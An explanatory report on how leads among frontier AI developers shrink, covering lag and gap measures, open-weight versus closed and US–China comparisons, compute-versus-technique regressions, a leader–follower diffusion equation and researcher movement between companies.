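# How frontier AI leads erode: researcher movement, publication, distillation, open weights and shared suppliers

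## What a lead is and how large AI leads have been

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In the United States they include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their closest Chinese competitors are Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI). A model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and modify it. Producing them takes data (text, code, images, tasks with checkable answers), compute (the processing capacity to run experiments, train models and serve them), and people who know how to combine the two.

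Most leading American developers keep their models' weights on servers they control and sell access to the models, while most leading Chinese developers release open-weight models, which anyone may download.

At any given time, one developer has the best model and the others are some distance behind. Capability constantly passes from leaders to followers as researchers change employers, companies publish papers and weights, and rivals train on each other's outputs. If a developer's lead eroded slowly enough, that developer might become impossible to displace. People were debating this possibility well before there were any leads to measure.

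### Lag, gap and catch-up time

The frontier is the highest capability any developer has reached at a given date. Three measures describe a follower's distance from it:

- *Calendar lag* is the time since the leader was at the follower's present level.
- *Capability gap* is the difference between the two on a capability scale at one moment.
- *Catch-up time* is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped.

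Suppose a leader scores 140 on some scale on 1 January and gains 2 points a month, reaching 152 on 1 July. A follower reaches 140 on 1 July. The calendar lag is six months and the capability gap is 12 points. If the follower gains 3 points a month, because copying is easier than inventing, its catch-up time to 152 is four months.

If the leader instead gains 4 points a month, it stands at 164 on 1 July. The calendar lag is still six months, but the gap has doubled to 24 points and the catch-up time has doubled to eight months. Nearly everyone reports leads as a lag in months, which doesn't show when the leader is speeding up.

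A *decisive lead* is one long enough for its holder to prevent rivals from ever catching up or resisting it. Whether a lead is decisive depends partly on how long the leader needs to do this, which benchmark scores don't measure. If rivals would take four months to catch up, that would be enough time for a leader that needed three months to shut them out, but not for one that needed five years.

### What people expected

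In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that whether one project gets far ahead depends on how long the "takeoff" lasts compared with the usual lag between competing projects. The takeoff is the rise from roughly human-level machine intelligence to something far beyond it. In past technology races, such as those for nuclear weapons and satellites, the runner-up had followed within months or a few years. If a takeoff lasted days or weeks, the front-runner would finish before anyone else began. If it lasted decades, several projects would go through it at the same time and none would get far ahead. Bostrom thought either outcome was possible for takeoffs of intermediate speed. He also noted that followers shrink a lead by copying the leader's ideas, which is easier where the law protects those ideas weakly.

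Six years earlier, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued over the same point on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky expected that an AI able to improve itself could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one, since each improvement would help produce the next. He doubted that rival systems with different internal designs could usefully trade parts. Hanson replied that farming and industry had each given their pioneers an advantage, but the gains spread as outsiders copied and traded. He expected AI projects that shared with a wide community to beat those that worked alone.

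The measurements below come from 2023 to 2026, when people still directed most AI research. They test Hanson's account of leakage fairly directly, but they are much weaker evidence about what would happen once AI systems did the research themselves.

### Putting models on one scale

Comparing models across years is harder than it sounds, because a test that separates good models from bad ones in 2023 is one that every serious model passes in 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, deals with this by combining many benchmarks into a single score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method comes from the statistics of school examinations. It gives each model one capability number *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, and assumes that

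$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the benchmark's slope determines how sharply scores rise around that point. A single fit to all the reported scores estimates every capability, difficulty and slope, so two models can be compared even if they haven't taken exactly the same tests. The units are arbitrary, set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) gets 130 points and GPT-5 (August 2025) gets 150. The frontier has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024.

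### Open-weight models against the closed frontier

In October 2025 Epoch AI compared the best open-weight models with the best models of any kind over the period since January 2023. It measured the calendar lag, which is how long open-weight models took to match the best model's capability, and the capability gap, which is the difference in capability at a given time. The lag averaged about 3 months (3.5 in the detailed estimate, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3), and the gap averaged 7 ECI points. The lag varied considerably. Open-weight developers took about 14 months to match GPT-4, but in mid-2024 Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

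In a second estimate, covering 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI found a lag of four months and a gap of 8 points. For each day in that window, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the frontier model was not significantly better. ECI scores carry error, so Epoch AI resampled the benchmark data many times and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. This test is generous, and the lag grows to six months under a stricter rule that requires the open-weight model's central score to be higher.

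The six-month figure looks closer to what most people mean by being behind. At 15 points a year, an 8-point gap is a little over six months of frontier progress. The rise from three months to four deserves little weight because the older estimate's uncertainty interval already includes four, and because one calculation averages over score levels and the other over days.

### The United States and China

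American developers made every model at the frontier between 2023 and the end of 2025. Epoch AI found that the best Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months during that period. The lag ranged from four to 14 months and was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first matched GPT-4.

The measured lag is seven months for Chinese models but three for open-weight models, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. Part of the difference probably arises because the US–China comparison treats two models as equal only if they are within 1 ECI point of each other, a narrower band than the one used in the statistical test for open weights. The groups also differed in the early years, when Meta, an American company, published some of the strongest open-weight models. From Llama 3.1 in July 2024 onwards, restricting the comparison to Chinese open-weight models changes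 the measured lag very little.

A newer Chinese model shows how much the measured lag depends on the choice of test. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and in the company's own results the model beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calculated that Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary ECI. Kimi K3 did well on tests of agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools) and of short coding problems, which together made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that feeds into the ECI, it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old.

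scaling01 also separates this backward-looking lag from a forward-looking one: how long until the laggard reaches today's best? Extending the trend lines, Chinese models would match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its announcement. That resembles catch-up time but is not quite the same, since the trend line assumes that followers go on learning from a leader who keeps moving. It is also a forecast, with a 90% range of roughly 9 to 14 months that takes the fitted trend for granted.

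### Public tests and secret ones

The measured lead of closed models over open-weight ones depends more on whether benchmark questions are public than on the choice of composite. On 17 benchmarks, nine with public questions and eight with private ones, the lead can be measured as the time between the first closed model crossing a score threshold and the first open-weight model crossing it. Thresholds are usually set every 5 percentage points. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several in September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 crossed the same ones in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. Based on about 110 such intervals, running into 2026, open-weight models trail by 4 to 6 months on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on the private ones.

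The most likely reason is that public questions end up in training data, and even a developer who filters them out can build training exercises that closely resemble the test. Open-weight developers have a particular motive to do this. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, presumes that the leading Chinese ones focus slightly more on benchmarks than American closed developers do, because they want to be seen as close behind the leaders. He also thinks it would be naive to attribute their results to overfitting, and calls the models genuinely strong.

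Some of the difference may come from how people run private tests. To keep the questions secret, evaluators often run Chinese open-weight models through outside hosting companies, where a faulty set-up can lower a model's score without evaluators noticing. Closed developers have also had a little exposure to two of the private benchmarks. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath material, and the ARC-AGI puzzles pass through closed developers' servers whenever someone tests a closed model on them. These flaws would make the private lag look too long, so 8 to 10 months may be somewhat high. Four months is more plausibly a floor, and Epoch AI itself names weaker performance on private benchmarks as a reason its estimate may be too low.

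### Is the gap closing?

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that followers are catching up faster. They divide the history of language models into three eras, each opened by a closed model, and describe the time open-weight developers took to match that model as halving with each era. The reasoning era began with o1-preview in September 2024, and DeepSeek matched it after 8.5 months. In the agentic era, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after 6 months.

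A drop from 8.5 to 4.8 is close to a halving, but a drop from 8.5 to 6 is not. They also chose the benchmarks themselves, and on those benchmarks Kimi K3 may outscore Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the model they still prefer for their daily work.

In the 17-benchmark comparison, by contrast, the lag was shortest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. Both findings can be true because one measures followers against the model that opened an era, which is a fixed target, and the other measures them against a frontier that kept moving. By the time GLM-5.2 appeared in June 2026, OpenAI had been selling GPT-5.5 for almost two months. Any single trend line is also hard to trust because, as Lambert notes, the abilities benchmark-makers care about change every 12 to 18 months. Followers can be catching up on the old abilities while leaders spend heavily on the new ones.

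### How often the lead changes hands

Leads among the top developers are shorter. GPT-4 led the ECI for 352 days after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to June 2026, with a median time in the lead of about seven weeks.

Companies have held the lead for a good deal longer than seven weeks suggests, because that figure is for individual models and a company often overtakes its own model. OpenAI's o1 took over from its o1-mini, so the company led for 194 days in a row, until March 2025. By the scores in the same dataset, OpenAI led again for about seven months, from the release of o3 in April 2025 to the release of Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro in November. Three newer OpenAI models took first place in turn during that period.

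The margins, however, are so thin that which model leads can depend on when one checks the scores, because Epoch AI refits the index as new results come in. In its May 2026 figures, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February, scored 156.6, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex at 155.9. A later edition of the dataset puts Gemini 3.1 Pro at 155.1, behind GPT-5.3 Codex. In that edition, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, a difference far smaller than the margin of error.

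A developer's lag also varies with its release schedule. One way to measure the lag is in months behind a straight line fitted to the index's frontier since April 2024. When the index used 37 benchmarks (it now uses more than 50), Google DeepMind ranged from slightly ahead of this line to 7.2 months behind it. Both extremes occurred in May 2024, presumably on either side of a release. OpenAI ranged from 1.6 months ahead to 5.7 months behind, and xAI from 1 month behind to 11.5 months behind.

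### Readings from late 2026

The most recent estimates mostly concern narrower skills, especially computer security. On 16 October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page listed a new result for Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model on Epoch's Cyber ECI. It matched the score the best closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. The Cyber ECI applies the method described above to about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can build a working exploit for a software flaw. In September, Epoch had found a lag of about 7 months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

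Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the preceding model, GLM-5.2, matched Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks and the older Opus 4.5 on longer simulated attacks, a lag of 4 to 7 months. AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for earlier open-weight models. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, but still significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

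Epoch AI's October figure is about cyber capability and compares GLM-5.3 with the past closed frontier. The Tom's Hardware article *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* presents it as a six-to-seven-month gap in intelligence between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, but the figure does not show how far apart those two models are in general.

The same article reports the newest Artificial Analysis scores: 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, the top public model, and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the top Chinese one. That 18-point gap is wider than the 12 points between Claude Opus 5 (51) and GLM-5.2 (39) in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs GLM-5.2*, which uses version 4.3 of the index. But the scores alone do not establish that the lead has grown, because the two comparisons use different models and Artificial Analysis changed its method over the weeks before the newer scores,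 adding tests on which Chinese models do slightly worse. Opus 5 was also not the top model on version 4.3; in September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first. Chinese developers may well have lost ground in late 2026, and Tom's Hardware suggests the lag could reach nine months as access to chips and to rivals' outputs tightens.

### Models nobody outside can test

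All of these figures compare released models, and companies hold models back. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it, though the analyst scaling01 cautions that this may not have been the model Anthropic eventually described. scaling01 estimates that Mythos Preview would score about 161 on the ECI, while the best public model on that date scored about 156. If the February version was already as good, the frontier was about 5 points above the best public model, or about four months of progress at the usual rate.

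Developers have held back trained models before. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They estimate that 114 days passed between the end of Mythos training and the release of Claude Fable 5, assuming training ended in mid-February.

Followers hold models back as well, so the correction is the difference between the two delays:

$$\text{true lag} = \text{public lag} + \text{leader's delay} - \text{follower's delay}$$

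If the public lag is four months, but the leader waits 114 days to release a model and the follower waits one month, the true lag is nearly seven months. Outsiders seldom know either delay, and a leader that stopped releasing its best models could extend its lead without this showing in public scores.

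## What separates a leader from a follower, and how the gap closes

Some of what puts a developer ahead can leak to its rivals. Ideas leak most easily, because a paper or a conversation may be enough to pass on a better training method, and the method works just as well for a rival. Tacit skill, such as recognising early that a training run is going wrong, is hard to write down, so it mostly spreads when people change companies. Rivals can also train on the leader's data if they get hold of it, or on the answers its models give to customers. They can get the model weights themselves by downloading them, if the leader releases them, or by stealing them.

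While a chip is running the leader's experiments, nobody else can use it, so a follower that wants the same capacity has to buy or rent its own. A follower also can't acquire the months the leader has already spent on experiments, but it can learn the results. If the leader tried ten methods and one worked, a follower that finds out which one can skip the other nine.

Compute already used falls in between, because its results remain in the finished model. A follower that downloads the model's weights or trains on its outputs benefits from the leader's compute, but still needs its own to build the next model.

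### How much of the frontier is compute

How much a follower can gain from leaks depends on how far the leader's advantage rests on technique. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated the contributions of technique and compute from 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. For each model they collected its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. They approximated its training compute as six operations per parameter (one of the model's learned numbers) for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. They then fitted the regression

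$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10} C + \delta_{\text{period}} + \nu_{\text{developer}} + \varepsilon$$

where $y$ is the score after a correction for guessing and $C$ is the training compute. The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. On the right, $\beta_c$ is the return to compute, and $\delta$ is the progress all developers shared by the period in which the model came out (there are three periods). The developer's own lasting advantage, or "secret sauce", is $\nu$, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains for the individual model.

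Ten times more compute raised the log-odds by 0.79, enough to take a score of 50% to about 69%. Dividing any other effect by that coefficient converts it into an equivalent multiple of compute. Shared progress between the first and last periods was worth 0.692, so its multiple is

$$10^{0.692/0.789} \approx 7.5$$

A developer working before October 2023 would have needed 7.5 times as much compute to get the same score as one working in late 2024 or early 2025. The estimate is just as high for a comparison with one working between late 2023 and mid-2024. These estimates suggest that shared progress stopped after mid-2024, but the margins of error are wide enough that it may have continued.

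The developer effects are larger and harder to interpret. Mertens and colleagues found that DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute as a comparison group of small developers. For Microsoft and Nvidia the multiple was about 61, but those companies mostly contributed small models to the data and don't lead the frontier. The coefficients for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI imply multiples of roughly 9 to 13, with standard errors nearly as large as the estimates, so the regression can't rule out that they had no advantage. Models from the same developer also differed greatly. After the adjustments for compute and period, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th.

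Compute explained 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models and 45% among ten major developers. The developer's identity explained 14 to 18%. Nearly half the variation in the full sample was specific to individual models.

Compute mattered much more at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues compared the best model in their first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best in their last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. They also compared the smallest models from major developers that scored at least 15%, starting with Google's Flan-UL2 and ending with Nvidia's Minitron 4B.

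| Contribution to the change in log-odds | Best model, 30.2% to 84.6% | Smallest model above 15%, 16.6% to 18.0% |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total (rounded) | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Compute accounted for 77% of the earlier frontier model's performance and 88% of the later one's, which the paper summarises as 80–90%. Below the frontier, the gains came from technique. The compute needed to pass 15% fell 50-fold, with shared progress and the developers' own methods contributing about equally. With small developers included, it fell almost 8,000-fold. A follower that only wants to match an old model can therefore do so with far less compute than the original needed.

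### What the 80–90% leaves out

The frontier figure explains why a leading model in 2025 was so much better than one in 2023, but not why one company was ahead of another on a given day. Compute grew about 5,000-fold between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, which would outweigh the effect of almost any secret technique. But if two rivals train models in the same month and one has three times the other's compute, a technique worth a tenfold increase in compute would decide which of them leads.

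The 5,000-fold growth is itself doubtful. Llama 2 70B was the best model in the sample's first period but not in the world, since GPT-4 had been out since March 2023. Developers of closed models seldom publish their training compute, so Mertens and colleagues used outside estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai, which they call highly uncertain. When they removed those models, the best model in the last period became DeepSeek V3, with about 80 times the compute of Llama 2 70B. Compute still contributed most, at +1.5, but shared progress contributed nearly half as much, at +0.7. (The components printed for this comparison don't add up to the printed total, so the proportions are rough.)

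The main results also rest on a single benchmark. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, compute explained about three-quarters of frontier performance and shared progress was worth a factor of 11. A bigger limitation is that the regression excludes ten reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The data don't record the compute these models use while answering, so including them would have biased the comparison. When Mertens and colleagues added them back as a check, frontier progress depended less on training compute. The data stop in March 2025, so the regression covers very little of the period in which reasoning models have set the frontier.

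Developer effects may include gains from distillation, which is the biggest problem with using them to study leakage. The paper lists "teacher models" among the things that could make a developer efficient. A company that trains a small model on a large model's outputs will look efficient because the compute formula counts only the small model's training. Nvidia, for example, made Minitron 4B by cutting down and retraining a larger model of its own. If the teacher belongs to a rival, the regression counts gains borrowed from that rival as the company's own secret sauce. The 61-fold figure is therefore a poor estimate of how much know-how companies have kept to themselves.

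### Gaps that close through diminishing returns

A gap can also shrink because the leader is getting less for its money. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, modelled a leader whose spending on compute grows about 3.6-fold a year and a developer that spends $1,000 on each new model for ever. Both benefit from cheaper hardware, which improves 1.4-fold a year, and better algorithms, which improve 2.8-fold. A model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, falls with effective compute according to

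$$\text{loss} = 1070\,C^{-0.155} + 1.7$$

More compute can't bring the loss below 1.7. The leader gets close to this limit first, and after that each extra dollar improves its model very little, while the cheap model is still improving quickly. With these numbers, the difference in loss peaks a little over three years after $1,000 was a state-of-the-art budget, then shrinks. An older estimate of the exponent puts the peak at about ten years.

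Neither developer in this model copies the other's systems, but the shared improvement in algorithms presumably spreads through people and papers, so some leakage remains. Gundlach and colleagues are also unsure whether the result holds for AI models trained with reinforcement learning or on data they generate themselves. Those models can go beyond imitating human text, so they may not all be approaching the same floor.

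Whether a gap closes also depends on how it is measured. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), which Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson co-wrote, proves that on any measure with a ceiling, the scores of two developers whose compute grows exponentially will eventually converge, even if one's compute grows much faster. If a leader scores 99% and a follower 90%, the gap is 9 points. If they later score 99.9% and 99%, the gap is 0.9 points, but the follower still makes ten times as many errors. Measures without a ceiling, such as the length of task a model can complete, may show a lasting or growing lead. The log-odds in the regression and the ECI have no ceiling, so they are better evidence than raw percentage scores of whether followers are catching up.

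### A leader–follower equation

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a preprint about international agreements to pause AI development, models how a gap changes from month to month. In its simplest form, the equation is

$$\text{follower's speed} = a + dG$$

Here $a$ is the progress per month from the follower's own research, $G$ is the capability gap, and $d$ is the diffusion rate, the share of the remaining gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader. The follower's compute mainly affects $a$. Published papers, released weights and researchers who change employers affect $d$.

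Suppose the leader halts when the gap is $G_0$. The gap then shrinks at the follower's speed. Writing $\dot G$ for the change in the gap per month,

$$\dot G = -(a + dG)$$

and the solution is

$$G(t) = \left(G_0 + \frac{a}{d}\right)e^{-dt} - \frac{a}{d}$$

The follower catches up at the time $T$ when this reaches zero, which happens when $e^{dT} = 1 + dG_0/a$. Taking logarithms gives the catch-up time:

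$$T = \frac{1}{d}\ln\left(1 + \frac{dG_0}{a}\right)$$

Now suppose the leader moves at a constant speed $v$, faster than the follower's own research speed $a$. The gap changes by $v - a - dG$ each month. The follower borrows more when the gap is larger, so a small gap grows and a large one shrinks until both move at the same speed, at a gap of $G^* = (v-a)/d$.

Gan gives this resting gap but does not turn it into a formula for the steady calendar lag. That takes one more line of arithmetic. The leader covers $v$ units a month, so it was at the follower's present level $G^*/v$ months ago, and

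$$L = \frac{1 - a/v}{d}$$

Take a leader that gains 1 unit a month, a follower whose own research yields 0.2, and a diffusion rate of 0.133 per month. The gap settles at 6 units and the lag at 6 months. At that distance the follower borrows 0.8 units a month, which with its own 0.2 is just enough to keep pace. If the leader then halts, one might expect the follower to draw level in 6 months, but it takes about 12:

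| Months after the halt | Gap left | Follower's speed | Part borrowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 12 | 0.0 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

The follower closes two-thirds of the gap in the first half of the year. After that it has less and less to copy, so by the end its own research sets the pace. A follower that did no research would never fully catch up with a leader that had stopped, and it would stay $1/d$ months behind one that kept moving, or 7.5 months in this example.

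The equation may also explain why lags could stay at a few months even while leaders speed up. If the leader in the example doubles its speed and nothing else changes, the lag eventually rises from 6 months to only 6.8. The gap more than doubles, to 13.5 units, and the catch-up time rises to about 17 months.

A follower's lag doesn't show how much of its progress comes from diffusion. In Gan's full model, research speeds up as compute grows and as AI systems help with the work. In one exercise, Gan held the lag at six months and varied the share of the follower's initial progress that came from diffusion. Catch-up took 12 months when that share was 81%, 7.6 months when it was 41%, and 6 months when it was zero. For a follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader, catch-up took 4.4 months.

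The formulas assume, for convenience, that borrowing is proportional to the gap, but real leaks are less regular. A released model becomes available all at once, and a follower that is very far behind may lack the compute or staff to use what it learns. The formulas are most believable for followers that are fairly close to the leader.

### Where the numbers come from

In Gan's baseline, the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from diffusion, at a rate of 10.6% of the gap per month. Nobody has measured either number. Gan assumed a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time, then solved for the values of the follower's own research and diffusion that would produce them. The 81% follows from the assumption that catching up takes about twice as long as the lag. In the simple equation, if the catch-up time stays at 12 months, the share from diffusion is 94% with a four-month lag and 58%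 with an eight-month lag.

According to Gan, both targets come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of regulatory proposals that the forecasting group developed in about a week. The post gives the figures for its main scenario "for the sake of example". No frontier developer has halted for long enough to show the real catch-up time.

The calibration implies that the follower's own research is equivalent to what the leader could do with 1.7% of its compute, which seems low for a developer only six months behind. If the true figure is higher, the follower would take less than a year to catch a leader that had halted.

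Economists have tried to measure leakage more directly in other industries. In 1985 Edwin Mansfield published data from 100 American firms on how quickly their secrets reached rivals. Rivals generally knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and detailed information on how a new product or process worked generally reached them within about a year.

If "about a year" were the lag of a follower that only copied, the diffusion rate would be 1/12, or 8.3% a month, not far below Gan's 10.6%. The comparison is loose because a firm can know how a rival's process works without being able to run it. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, a later study based on citations, found longer delays, with the most common lag between firms being 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. Citations capture a later stage, when the second firm has learned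 of an idea, used it and published its own work.

Followers in AI have usually matched the leaders' models within four to ten months, sooner than many firms in Mansfield's study learned the details of a rival's product. Either AI secrets leak unusually fast or the followers do much of the work themselves, and the lag alone doesn't show which.

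## How researchers carry know-how between developers

Researchers who move from one AI developer to another have to leave code, documents and model weights behind, but they keep what they have learned to do, much of which is tacit.

Part of a researcher's know-how is knowing what fails, such as a change to a model's design that helps small models but not large ones. This can save a new employer a lot of compute, because AI companies use most of their compute on experiments, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an Epoch AI essay on how developers with little compute compete.

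Experience also helps when a large training run goes wrong. The loss sometimes jumps partway through. It may recover by itself, or the engineers may have to return to a saved copy of the model and skip the data that caused the trouble. Waiting too long or restarting unnecessarily wastes days of work on thousands of chips. The few people who have been through several large runs are better at guessing which to do. Google once employed most of the engineers with long experience of building broad AI models, according to The Straits Times' *Google AI veterans depart in seismic leadership shift* (2026).

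Researchers use similar judgement to choose how much code, mathematics and ordinary text to train on. In reinforcement learning, they have to design rewards that a model can't earn by exploiting the scoring rule instead of solving the task. They also know which colleagues really did the work behind a result, so one departure often leads to others.

Papers leave out most of this know-how, even when the authors have nothing to hide. A paper describes the method that worked, and its authors get little credit for listing those that failed. Some of the know-how applies only to one company's chips and software, and some is a feel for when a graph looks wrong. Confidentiality agreements and trade secret law can forbid people to disclose specific information, but, as the legal scholar Abiri (2025) points out in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, they do not stop people from taking general expertise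 and methods with them.

Researchers' knowledge of a former employer's methods goes out of date because it ends when they leave. But developers often finish models months before releasing them, so a new hire may have worked on a model that nobody else at the new company has seen.

### The main moves

In 2017 eight Google researchers published "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. All eight had left Google by the end of 2023. Aidan Gomez co-founded Cohere in 2019, Łukasz Kaiser joined OpenAI in 2021, and Llion Jones co-founded Sakana AI in 2023. Noam Shazeer left in 2021 to start the chatbot company Character.AI.

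Several of OpenAI's leaders have left to start their own AI companies. Dario Amodei, who had led its research, founded Anthropic in 2021 with colleagues, several of whom had co-written the GPT-3 paper. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, started Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Mira Murati, its chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025, and about 20 former OpenAI employees joined her, according to Verdict's *AI startups are losing talent; Are defections the de facto*. Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who had helped create the first Llama model at Meta, left to found Mistral AI in Paris in April 2023 with Arthur Mensch of DeepMind.

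Newcomer's *Hot AI Summer* recounts how Meta tried to regain expertise in the summer of 2025 by hiring Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI, and offering researchers nine-figure deals. Mark Zuckerberg often made the offers himself, to staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apple. Anthropic's Dario Amodei refused to match them, saying this would be unfair to equally good engineers whom Meta hadn't approached, according to OODA Loop. After reportedly failing to buy Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines, Meta hired a co-founder from each.

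The flow in 2026 ran mostly out of Google and into Anthropic and OpenAI:

- In January, two co-founders of Thinking Machines, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, went to OpenAI.
- In February, David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing system AlphaGo, left DeepMind. His start-up, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in its first round.
- On 19 May, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, joined Anthropic's pre-training team, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026).
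- In June, Shazeer left Google for OpenAI. Within days John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left for Anthropic, and two more AlphaFold researchers soon followed him.
- On 5 August, Google announced that Jeff Dean, its chief scientist for AI, was leaving with Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals to found Discovery Loop, which plans to automate machine learning research.

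Shazeer and Vinyals had jointly led Gemini, Google's main family of models, and Google lost both within two months. But it kept some connection to the Discovery Loop founders. Google invested in the start-up and supplies its cloud computing, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the two companies would work together on machine learning systems, according to The Indian Express' *Meet Discovery Loop, AI startup launched by Google DeepMind’s top researchers* (2026).

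### How many people leave

The moves of famous researchers are a poor guide to how many people move between developers. Two companies have tried to measure this movement using large sets of career data. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, calculated how many employees were still at each developer two years after joining. Zeki Data, a British company, used public information to follow 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. Nolan (2026) reported Zeki's results in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*.

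| Developer | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Arrivals per departure (Nolan) | Annual growth in research and engineering staff (Nolan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 | 152% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 2 | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 | 97% |
| Meta | 64% | 3 | not given |

The arrivals column covers 2025, except for DeepMind's figure, which covers the third quarter of 2026. DeepMind had about 12 arrivals per departure in the second quarter of 2023.

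Anthropic's ratio of 22 arrivals to each departure mostly reflects its growth. If a company's staff grows by 152% in a year at that ratio, departures equal about 7% of its starting staff. The same calculation for OpenAI gives about 21%. SignalFire's retention figures imply annual losses of about 11% at Anthropic and 18% at OpenAI. The estimates match only loosely, partly because Zeki's growth rates are averages over several years, but both sources indicate that OpenAI loses people considerably faster. SignalFire (2026) put attrition among engineers in the wider technology industry at about 9%.

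Many who leave go straight to competitors. Of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. A year earlier, SignalFire found that almost 11 engineers moved from DeepMind to Anthropic for each one who moved the other way, and that the ratio between OpenAI and Anthropic was eight to one in Anthropic's favor, as Fortune (2025) reported. A small company that is hiring fast tends to have a lopsided ratio because it has fewer people to lose.

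These rates make a widely known technique hard to keep. Two-year retention of 78% means that about 6% of DeepMind's staff leave in any six months. If 60% of them join one of those three rivals, each employee has about a 3.6% chance of doing so in that time. When $n$ people know a technique and decide independently whether to leave, the chance that at least one of them joins one of the three rivals is

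$$1-(1-0.036)^n$$

If five people know a technique, the chance that at least one of them joins a rival within half a year is 17%. It rises to 52% for 20 people and 84% for 50. The calculation combines figures for different years and different kinds of staff. Colleagues also tend to leave together, which lowers the chance for any one technique, and people who move may keep the secret. Even so, followers usually trail leaders by about half a year, and in that time a rival would probably hire at least one of 50 people who use a method every day.

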